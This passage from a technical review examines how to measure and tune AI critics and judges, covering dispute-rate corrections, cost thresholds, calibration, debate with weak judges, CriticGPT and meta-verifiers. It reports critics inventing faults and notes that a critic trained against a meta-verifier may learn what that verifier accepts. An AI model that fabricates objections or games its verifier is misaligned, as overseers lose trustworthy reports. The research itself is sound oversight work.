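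The estimate can be negative when a critic disputes fewer claims than its false-alarm rate predicts. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers made similar points, and set negative results to zero.

When errors are rare, small mistakes in estimating F matter a great deal. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives the example of a true rate of 0.1%. At that rate, even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags mistaken. Correcting for this requires knowing F precisely, but a sample of 1,000 correct items would contain only about one false alarm, too few for a precise estimate.

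The correction also assumes that H and F are the same on the new claims as on the labelled ones, though the error rate can change. In a *Causal Judge Evaluation* test, the correction stayed accurate to within about 0.7 points on average when only the share of correct answers shifted. But if the new errors are subtler than the labelled ones, the critic's hit rate will be lower than the evaluator thinks, and the corrected error rate will be too low.

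*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a comparison between two models can be badly distorted when the judge is less accurate on one model's answers. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The judge, Mistral Large, had an H − F of only 0.09 on Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's, and its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same H and F increased the error, putting Gemma 33 points behind, and the 95% interval of 19 to 49 points made the wrong result look certain.

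Measuring H and F separately for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Fiedler had better results with PPI++, a method that starts from the accuracy of the labelled answers and uses the judge's other verdicts only to adjust it. The adjustment is smaller when the judge is worse. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 15 points instead of 5.

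Fiedler recommends reporting H − F, with confidence intervals, for each model being compared. A large gap between the two is a reason not to share a correction, but a small gap doesn't mean that sharing one is safe. On maths questions, where the measured gap could have been due to chance, the shared correction turned a true lead of 0.3 points for Gemma into a deficit of 8.9.

Even a sound correction may leave too much uncertainty to tell which of two conditions was better. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), for example, reports a corrected difference with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7 points.

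### Choosing a threshold by cost

Correcting a dispute rate does not change the individual verdicts. To decide which claims a critic should dispute, a developer needs to know how serious each kind of mistake is.

Suppose a missed error costs M and a false alarm costs A. The cutoff works as it did for training rewards, with M in place of the reward for a hit and A in place of the penalty for a false alarm. If p is the probability that a claim is wrong, disputing costs less on average than accepting when

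p > A / (A + M)

If the penalty is 1 for a false alarm and 9 for a missed error, the critic should dispute any claim whose chance of being wrong is above 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. For a claim with a 20% chance of being wrong, the average penalty is 1.8 for accepting it and 0.8 for disputing it, so the critic should dispute it even though it is probably correct.

The cost rule settles the earlier comparison between critics A and B, which were equally skilled. A caught 90% of wrong claims with a false-alarm rate of 30%, and B caught 70% with a false-alarm rate of 10%. These are the total costs of their mistakes on 1,000 claims, with a false alarm costing 1:

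| Claims that are wrong | Cost of a missed error | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 260 | 140 |
| 20% | 9 | 420 | 620 |
| 5% | 9 | 330 | 230 |

When 20% of claims are wrong, A is better if a missed error is more than four times as harmful as a false alarm. When only 5% are wrong, B is better even if a missed error is nine times as harmful.

The cutoff is 0.10 in both of the last two rows, but the same apparent fault implies a different probability that the claim is wrong. Suppose a claim has an apparent fault that is equally common among wrong and correct claims. In a batch where 20% of claims are wrong, this claim has a 20% chance of being wrong, so the critic should dispute it. In a batch where 5% are wrong, the chance is 5%, so the critic should accept it. A critic should therefore be more lenient toward apparent faults when the writing model improves.

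Besides accepting or disputing a claim, a critic can send it to a person for review. Suppose a false alarm carries a loss of 1, a missed error a loss of 9, and a review a loss of 0.5, and that the review always gets the right answer. If p is the probability that the claim is wrong, accepting has the lowest expected loss when p is below about 0.06, and disputing without a review has the lowest when p is above 0.50. Claims in between should go to a person.

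Some critics give only a yes or no. A developer can still try several prompts on labelled claims, estimate the total harm from each prompt's mistakes at the error rate expected in use, and choose the prompt with the lowest total. Testing that prompt on fresh labelled claims is worthwhile because its low total may be partly due to chance.

### Stated confidence

The rule for when to dispute a claim works only if p is a calibrated probability that the claim is wrong. Without calibration, claims scored 0.10 might be wrong 10% of the time, or 2%, or 40%. A critic's confidence in its verdicts must be calibrated too. If it accepts a claim with 90% confidence, it gives the claim a 10% chance of being wrong, which is exactly the cutoff when missing an error is nine times as bad as disputing a correct claim. If such acceptances are wrong 30% of the time, the critic is accepting claims that it should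 dispute.

*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) defines the two usual measures of how well confidence matches results. To get the expected calibration error, or ECE, an evaluator sorts verdicts into groups with similar confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share that were right:

ECE = Σ (verdicts in group / all verdicts) × |share right − average confidence|

The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one:

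Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

Lower is better for both. Here are three critics that each gave 20 verdicts and got 15 right:

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on ten verdicts (nine right), 60% on the other ten (six right) | 0 | 0.165 |
| 75% on every verdict | 0 | 0.188 |
| 95% on every verdict | 0.20 | 0.228 |

The critic that always states 95% is overconfident by 20 points. The other two have a perfect ECE, but only the one that varies its confidence helps identify which verdicts to recheck. The Brier score rewards this variation, unlike ECE, but it also depends on how many verdicts are right, so it isn't a pure measure of calibration.

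### Lenz's confidence scores

The five fact-checking systems in the Lenz study rated their confidence in each verdict from 1 to 10. According to *Beyond Benchmarks*, 76% of the ratings were 9 or 10, and the systems' average ratings ranged from 8.2 for Claude to 9.5 for Gemini.

The systems used the confidence scale differently. Krippendorff's α was 0.44 for confidence and 0.77 for verdicts. Gemini rated its confidence 1 on 24 claims and 8 or higher on all the others. Its verdicts on those 24 claims were all "True" or "False", the two verdicts that systems usually gave with high confidence. Gemini may sometimes have used 1 to mean 100%, but that is a guess.

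The systems agreed more when they were all highly confident. All five rated their confidence at least 9 on 451 claims, and only 3% of those claims had verdicts two or more steps apart. Of the 149 claims where at least one system rated its confidence 6 or lower, 54% had verdicts that far apart.

The 3% is a little less impressive than it looks, because the systems were most confident when they answered "True" and some of this agreement would therefore occur by chance. The α statistic, which allows for chance agreement, was 0.73 on the 451 claims, slightly lower than on the whole set.

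None of this shows whether the confidence was justified, because systems that relied on the same bad sources could agree confidently on a wrong verdict. Calculating ECE or the Brier score requires knowing which verdicts were right.

### Confidence scored against labels

Studies with labels have found substantial overconfidence. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 judges on 350 pairs of answers, one correct and one subtly wrong. For each pair, the judge chose an answer and stated its confidence. GPT-4o was right 50% of the time, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.39. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 64% of the time, with an ECE of 0.18, and DeepSeek-R1 77%, with an ECE of 0.12.

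Some judges in this test scored well below the roughly 50% expected from guessing between two answers. The scoring probably counted some unusable or inconsistent answers as wrong, which would make the judges look more overconfident than they were. The models are also old now.

In October 2026, Lukassen and colleagues tested newer judges called typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. On pairs of answers to ordinary user requests, their ECE ranged from 0.07 to 0.25. Solar Decide, the worst calibrated, had an average confidence of 90% but was right 67% of the time. On pairs of maths and science answers, Solar Decide's ECE was only 0.03, while Kev 4B's was 0.20, up from 0.10 on user requests.

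A critic can be well calibrated on one set of claims and badly calibrated on another. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) studied whether a correction to a judge's confidence carries over from one set to another. They asked 13 mostly small judges for the probability that an answer was correct, on eight kinds of task including maths, coding and summarising.

One of the tested corrections is temperature scaling, which converts a probability into log-odds, divides by a number T and converts back. With T = 2, a stated 95% becomes 81%, and 50% stays at 50%. This changes the probabilities but not how the claims rank by probability, so the critic's ability to tell wrong claims from correct ones stays the same.

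Fitting this correction with 16 labelled answers from the new task did harm in 9% of cases, compared with 34% for a similar correction fitted on a different task. The second correction had two adjustable numbers instead of one, so the source of the labels may not explain the whole gap. Afrin and Shihab also proved that no method can guarantee calibration on a new task from unlabelled answers alone without assumptions about how the new task relates to the old one. A few labels from the new task seem to be more useful than a large set from another task.

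Fewer studies cover checking single claims. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) tested models on three labelled fact-checking datasets. A measure combining the models' internal certainty with the consistency of their reasoning was better calibrated than their stated confidence. Developers who can compute this measure probably shouldn't rely on a critic's stated confidence.

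*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) looked at 100 claims in biographies that models had written. The models' average confidence was 92% for the 83 claims that the evidence supported and 83% for the five that it contradicted. Five false claims are too few to estimate calibration, but the models' confidence in them was clearly still high. The models were rating their own claims, and their confidence may be lower when they rate someone else's.

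Calibration also varies a lot among models that answer questions. On the multiple-choice questions in *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had a Brier score of 0.103 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had 0.367. Newer models weren't always better calibrated than older ones, so a developer who upgrades a critic should check its calibration again.

### Consistency and accuracy

The simplest way to test a critic's consistency is to ask it the same question twice. This requires no labels, but it doesn't measure accuracy, because a critic can repeat the same mistake. In a test by Lukassen and colleagues, Kev 4B gave the same verdict both times on every pair of answers to user requests, but it agreed with the dataset's labels only 65% of the time.

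Another kind of consistency is whether answers that satisfy one item on a checklist tend to satisfy the others. The Kuder–Richardson coefficient, or KR-20, measures this for yes-or-no items, and teachers use it to judge the reliability of exams. It requires no labels, so an evaluator might calculate it from a critic's verdicts and treat the result as the critic's reliability.

Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows why this is a mistake. He built 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten facts. He included some of the facts in each answer and replaced most of the others with similar but different statements, so he knew which facts each answer contained. Claude Haiku 4.5 then marked every fact as present or absent, and gave usable verdicts on 180 answers.

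KR-20 was 0.5223 for Haiku's verdicts, 4.7% of which were wrong, and 0.5231 for the true labels, so a perfect judge would have looked no more reliable than Haiku. The near-exact match is partly luck, because errors scattered at random at the same rates would have lowered the coefficient to about 0.47. A perfect judge would still have scored only 0.52 because KR-20 depends heavily on the answers being judged. In Zhu's simulations, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 when the judge's error rate stayed the same and only how much the answers differed in their number of facts changed.

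The labels showed that nearly all of Haiku's mistakes were lenient, which KR-20 could not reveal. Haiku accepted 10.4% of the facts that were absent and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of its 85 mistakes, and those five are the ones to rewrite first.

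## Whether a critic's objections are correct and useful

A critic can be right that an answer is wrong and still be wrong about why. Take this short proof that n² + n is even for every whole number n: "For n = 1 to 10, the results are 2, 6, 12, 20, 30, 42, 56, 72, 90 and 110. These are all even, so n² + n is always even." The statement is true, but ten examples don't prove it. Four critics might reject the proof with these objections:

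| Objection | Is the fault real? | Is it the fault that matters? | Does it help with the repair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "At n = 5 the result is 35, which is odd." | No | No | No |
| "The proof leaves out n = 0." | Yes | No | Hardly |
| "Ten examples don't cover every number." | Yes | Yes | A little |
| "Ten examples don't cover every number. Write n² + n as n(n + 1): one of two neighbouring numbers is always even." | Yes | Yes | Yes |

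All four critics' objections count as hits. But the first critic made up its reason, since 5² + 5 is 30, and an author who believed the objection would abandon a true statement. The second critic is right that the proof skips zero, but adding zero to the list would leave the proof just as faulty.

A critic's false-alarm rate partly shows whether its objections are correct, because a critic that invents faults will probably invent them in correct proofs too. But a critic could correctly judge that a proof is weak and then make up the reason. Its hit rate and false-alarm rate would both look good, but its objections would be useless to anyone trying to fix the proof.

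### Correct rejections without good reasons

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines the reasoning behind verdicts as well as counting them. In its debates, a strong model called the proposer solves a problem, and the same model, acting as critic, agrees or disagrees with the solution. Both argue their case, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is right. In the comparison setup, called consultancy, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. The problems were 976 programming tasks, whose solutions could be checked with hidden tests, and 120 logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, whose solutions must match a grid exactly.

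The main measure was macro-F1, which averages an F1 score for finding wrong solutions and an F1 score for finding correct ones.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | +14.0 points |
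| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programs | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 points |

The critic clearly helped three of the five judges, and the two smallest changes could be due to chance. For Qwen3.5-35B, the published figures imply that the judge's hit rate rose from about 39% to 67% while its false-alarm rate stayed at about 5%, so the judge became more accurate and not just stricter. Part of that gain came from a low baseline, though. With a simpler prompt, the judge started from a higher score, and adding the critic raised it by only 7.3 points.

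Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps when it is better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checks the critic's points instead of summarising them. Neither condition held for the two pairs that didn't benefit, so the study can't separate the effects of the two conditions, and five pairs are too few to confirm the conclusion. The judges' behaviour changed a lot, however. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict, it had done some checking of its own in 82% of the reviewed cases without a critic, but only 31% after a debate.

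These figures come from Claude Opus, which read samples of the verdicts and classified how the judge had reached them. For the weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, Opus labelled 30–75% of the correct rejections "lucky", depending on the format, meaning that the judge rejected a wrong program without doing the work that would justify it. In full debates, Qwen3-4B rejected about 57% of wrong programs. If 30–75% of those rejections were lucky, it had good grounds for rejecting only 14–40% of the wrong programs.

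Nobody has compared the labels with a human reader's, and "lucky" may be too harsh. Qwen3-4B rejected only about 12% of correct programs in full debates. Blind guessing would reject correct and wrong programs equally often, so it can explain at most 12 of the 57 points, or about a fifth of the correct rejections. In many of the other cases, the judge may have trusted the critic. That is reasonable when the critic is usually right, but then the judge's agreement doesn't provide a second check.

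One debate shows how a good objection can fail. A program printed 4 for the input 0, where the correct output was 1. The critic, gpt-oss-120B, picked out this input but said that the program printed 0. The judge then drew up a table that wrongly showed the program handling 0 as a special case, and accepted the program with 99% confidence. Running the program on this input would have exposed both models' mistakes.

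The critics also invented faults. The published shares imply that they disputed 1–3% of correct puzzle solutions and 4–16% of correct programs. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a false account of what a program does can easily seem plausible to a judge that can't run it, whereas a false rule for a puzzle soon contradicts the worked examples. In one case, a critic stepped through a correct program by hand, left out a subtraction, and concluded that it would print −1 instead of 3. When the proposer pointed out the missing step, the critic repeated the mistake.

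### Planted bugs and invented ones

OpenAI had encountered invented faults two years earlier with CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained it to comment on Python code that ChatGPT had written. They paid programmers to plant subtle bugs in the code and describe each one as if they had caught it in a review. The programmers also had to check that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts.

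Programmers could use the descriptions to score the critic's reasons. They compared four critiques of the same code and rated each from 1 to 7 on whether it found the planted bug, whether it missed anything serious, and whether it contained invented bugs or nitpicks (complaints too minor to be worth making). A critique that rejected the code because of an imaginary problem got no credit for the planted bug.

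Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught more planted bugs than the human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. For bugs that ChatGPT had made in its own code, programmers preferred the models' critiques to the human ones 63% of the time. But the models invented bugs and nitpicked much more often than people did. CriticGPT did so less than ChatGPT, though the researchers described its rate as quite high.

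The two results are connected. The more problems a critique listed, the more likely it was to include the real bug, and the more likely it was to include a false one. McAleese and colleagues built a search procedure that let them choose a point on this trade-off. It produced 28 candidate critiques for each piece of code and picked the one with the highest score:

score = quality rating from a reward model + bonus × number of passages criticised

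Suppose a critique with two comments has a quality rating of 2.0 and one with five comments has a rating of 1.4. With a bonus of 0.1 per comment, the short critique scores higher, at 2.2 to 1.9. With a bonus of 0.3, the long one does, at 2.9 to 2.6. The researchers could therefore make the critic stricter by raising the bonus, without retraining it, but they didn't know which bonus would be best for training other models.

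"LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs" also tested people and CriticGPT together. The reviewers started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. They often deleted comments and less often added any. These teams found about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, with fewer invented bugs and nitpicks. The teams still reported more invented bugs and nitpicks than people working without the model, so the reviewers must have let some bad comments through.

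In another test, CriticGPT looked for problems in ChatGPT answers that a person had rated "flawless", most of which weren't about code. When it claimed to find one, a reviewer reread the answer along with the criticism. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. A second reviewer who saw no criticism rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time.

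The comparison suggests that CriticGPT found real problems that people had missed, but it isn't quite fair, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic picked out, and a criticism might have swayed some reviewers. The 24% also means that about three quarters of CriticGPT's objections didn't identify a serious problem, although some of those may have been correct about a minor one.

### Checking the objections themselves

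A developer can train a critic to give correct verdicts without teaching it to give correct reasons. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe this problem in a critic of mathematical proofs. The critic lists a proof's faults and then gives the proof a score of 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. Mathematicians had scored a sample of proofs on the same scale. The critic's reward depended on how close its score was to theirs:

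reward = 1 − |critic's score − expert's score|

If the expert gives the n² + n proof a 0, a critic that also gives it a 0 earns the full reward of 1, whether it correctly objects that ten examples aren't enough or wrongly claims that 5² + 5 is odd.

To fix this, Shao and colleagues added a second critic, which they call a meta-verifier, to check the first one's objections. It reads the problem, the proof and the criticism, and judges whether the faults exist and whether they justify the score. They trained it on criticisms rated by mathematicians, then multiplied the first critic's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. If the meta-verifier rates the claim about 5² + 5 as 0, the first critic gets no reward for it, even though its verdict on the proof was right.

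After the critic was trained to get high ratings from the meta-verifier, the average rating of its objections rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores for the proofs were as accurate as before. Measures based on verdicts alone would have shown no improvement. Because the meta-verifier also gave these ratings, some of the gain may come from the critic learning what the meta-verifier accepts. Ratings from mathematicians would be a stronger test.

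Checking an objection is easier than finding a fault, so a critic can search more aggressively if a meta-verifier checks its objections. Suppose a critic finds the fault in a bad proof 40% of the time and invents one in a good proof 10% of the time. If it makes eight independent attempts and one objection is enough to reject a proof, it rejects 98% of bad proofs but also 57% of good ones. Now suppose a meta-verifier upholds 95% of the real objections and 10% of the invented ones. The critic still rejects 98% of bad proofs, but only 8% of good ones. The benefit would be smaller in practice because one model usually makes the same mistakes across repeated attempts.

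Shao and colleagues used a more cautious version of this to label new proofs. The critic examined each proof several times, and the meta-verifier checked each objection several times. A proof got a low score only if the meta-verifier upheld, by majority vote, enough of the critiques that gave it that score. If the meta-verifier upheld no objections, the proof got a 1. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely. They report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments but give no figure.

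### What developers report about code review

Code review shows whether people act on a critic's objections. The main figures come from companies describing their own products. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports how OpenAI's programmers responded to the reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* gives the figures for Anthropic's reviewer.

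| Company | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Comments that led the author to change the code | 52.7% |
| OpenAI | The same, for code written entirely by Codex | 46% |
| OpenAI | The same, for code written by people | 53% |
| Anthropic | Findings that engineers marked as incorrect | Under 1% |
| Anthropic | Changes of over 1,000 lines that got findings | 84%, with 7.5 issues on average |
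| Anthropic | Changes of under 50 lines that got findings | 31%, with 0.5 issues on average |

OpenAI measured how often engineers fixed the issues its reviewer raised, while Anthropic measured how often they marked an issue as incorrect. Anthropic's much better figure therefore doesn't show that its reviewer is more accurate, because engineers may ignore a comment they think is wrong or trivial. If engineers fixed 53 of 100 issues, ignored 46 and marked one as incorrect, OpenAI's measure would give 53% and Anthropic's would give 1%. The true precision could be anywhere from 53% to 99%, or a little lower than 53%, since engineers sometimes change code just to satisfy a reviewer.

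According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic also reported that the share of proposed changes with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it adopted the tool. This is closer to a dispute rate than a measure of quality, because it doesn't show how many comments described real bugs.

Elasky and colleagues, who had no product to sell, used tests to determine which programs were wrong. Their figures imply that when a critic disputed a program, the program was wrong 67–85% of the time, depending on the model. For the puzzles, the range was 92–97%. These were short, self-contained problems, not changes to a company's software, and the percentages count a verdict as correct even if the critic's reason for it was wrong.

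Giving the critic better evidence seems to improve its objections. OpenAI found that GPT-5 caught many serious problems when given only the changed lines of code, but also raised many false alarms. When it could also read the rest of the codebase and run the code to check its behavior, it caught more of the serious problems and raised fewer false alarms.

### How criticism by people and models differs

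A critic can make correct objections but still focus on the wrong things. Yang, Thelwall and He (2026), in *Beyond Human-Likeness*, compared human and model reviews of papers submitted to the ICLR 2025 conference. They split the reviews into criticisms and questions, and classified each by its subject, how the reviewer argued the point, and what the reviewer asked of the authors.

People were more likely than the models to challenge a paper's ideas, contribution or place in its field, and to ask questions that pointed towards a revision. A person might ask whether a paper's central comparison supports its main claim and suggest a better comparison. The models explained more, drew more connections between parts of a paper, and set out their arguments more explicitly. A model might explain at length how one of the assumptions affects the results.

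The researchers also tried a prompt that emphasised what expert reviewers tend to care about, such as the importance of the problem and whether the evidence supports the claims. On a sample of 600 papers, this prompt made the models more like people in some respects, but it mostly strengthened the models' existing tendencies.

These categories don't show whether the criticisms were true. An explicit argument can make a false criticism more convincing, and some reviewers' criticisms rest on a false premise or ask for something the paper already contains. Yang, Thelwall and He cite earlier research in which models agreed only moderately with experts about which review comments had these flaws. Checking objections with a second model may therefore work less well for scientific papers than for proofs.

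### Is a stricter critic a better critic?

Someone who prefers strict critics could defend them with this argument:

1. A critic that disputes more claims catches more errors.
2. A false dispute does little harm compared with a missed error.
3. Readers can sort the valid disputes from the mistaken ones.
4. Therefore, a stricter critic is a better critic.

The first premise is usually true for a single critic, since lowering its threshold raises its hit rate. But each additional error it catches comes with more false alarms than the last. On the earlier batch of 1,000 claims, lowering critic B's threshold to match critic A's adds 40 hits and 160 false alarms, so one in five of the extra disputes is right. Lowering A's threshold further, to c = −1, adds about 14 hits and 190 false alarms, so only about one in fourteen is right.

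With two different critics, the stricter one may catch hardly any more errors, as happened with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the PolitiFact claims.

Asking for strictness can also lead a critic to invent faults. The original prompt in the debate study told judges to distrust the proposer's defence and trace the program themselves. One judge rejected a correct program, claiming that it overwrote the last item in a list, although the line above prevented that. Elasky and colleagues suspected that the prompt had encouraged such inventions. Removing those instructions and two others raised Qwen3.5-35B's macro-F1 in consultancy by about 8 points. But gpt-oss-20B did worse without them, partly because it gave more verdicts in an unreadable format.

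The claim that false disputes do little harm is most plausible when no person has to read them. Trębacz and colleagues say that the automatic checks used in training can be oversensitive without doing much harm. Accepting a wrong answer reinforces bad reasoning, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward. A single false alarm might also be worth tolerating to catch a serious security flaw.

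In everyday use, someone has to check every dispute, including the valid ones. OpenAI's reviewer is supposed to make a comment only if its expected benefit is positive:

P × S − V − (1 − P) × A > 0

A comment is worth making when P > (V + A) / (S + A), where P is the probability that the comment is right, S is what a correct comment saves, V is the effort of checking it, and A is the damage from a false alarm. If V were zero, this would be the same cutoff as in the earlier rule for choosing a threshold. Suppose checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. If catching a bug would save an hour, it is worth mentioning when the critic is at least about 21% sure of it. If catching it would save only 6 minutes, the critic needs to be about 94% sure. A typo whose correction would save 4 minutes is never worth mentioning.

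False disputes can do more harm when a model repairs the work automatically. A critic might dispute the correct opening date of the Suez Canal, for instance, and the writing model might replace 1869 with 1896. Suppose a writing model successfully fixes 80% of the wrong claims that a critic disputes, but spoils 20% of the correct ones. These are the numbers of wrong claims, out of 1,000, before and after one round of repair:

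| Wrong claims before | After repair with critic A | After repair with critic B |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 104 | 104 |
| 50 | 71 | 41 |

In the first row, A catches 40 more errors than B, but its extra false alarms cancel out the benefit. In the second row, where the original text was better, A's objections leave the text with more errors than it started with. The 20% is an assumption, but not an extreme one. In Kim and Khashabi's side-by-side comparisons, models abandoned 31% of their correct answers.

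A system can limit the damage from bad revisions by keeping the original and replacing it only if the revision is better. DeepSeek's proof-writing system similarly kept a pool of proofs, wrote new versions in response to objections, and carried the highest-scoring ones forward. Expert graders gave the proofs it produced this way 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for undergraduates. This shows that revising in response to a critic can work, at least when the critic's objections are mostly sound.

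The CriticGPT teams give some support to the final premise, that readers can sort the disputes, because people in those teams removed many of the bad comments. But sorting takes time, and a reader who can check only some of the disputes may find more errors with the more lenient critic. When 200 of 1,000 claims are wrong, someone who checks 100 disputes at random will find about 43 errors with A and 64 with B. The reader will find more errors with A only by checking more than about 327 of its 420 disputes.

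Readers may also stop paying attention. Trębacz and colleagues warn that people bypass slow or noisy tools, and they chose to let their own tool miss some bugs so that programmers would trust the comments it did make. The risk is greater when fewer claims are wrong. If 5% are wrong, only 14% of A's disputes are right, and a reader who has dismissed six in a row may not look closely at the seventh.

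A lenient critic is also risky, because programmers may treat a review with no comments as proof that the code is safe. Making every critic stricter could prevent this, but it would add false alarms everywhere. Elasky and colleagues suggest rewarding critics for objections that a reader can test and allowing them to agree when they find nothing wrong. For example, if a critic says a program fails on a particular input, the reader can run the program on that input to check.
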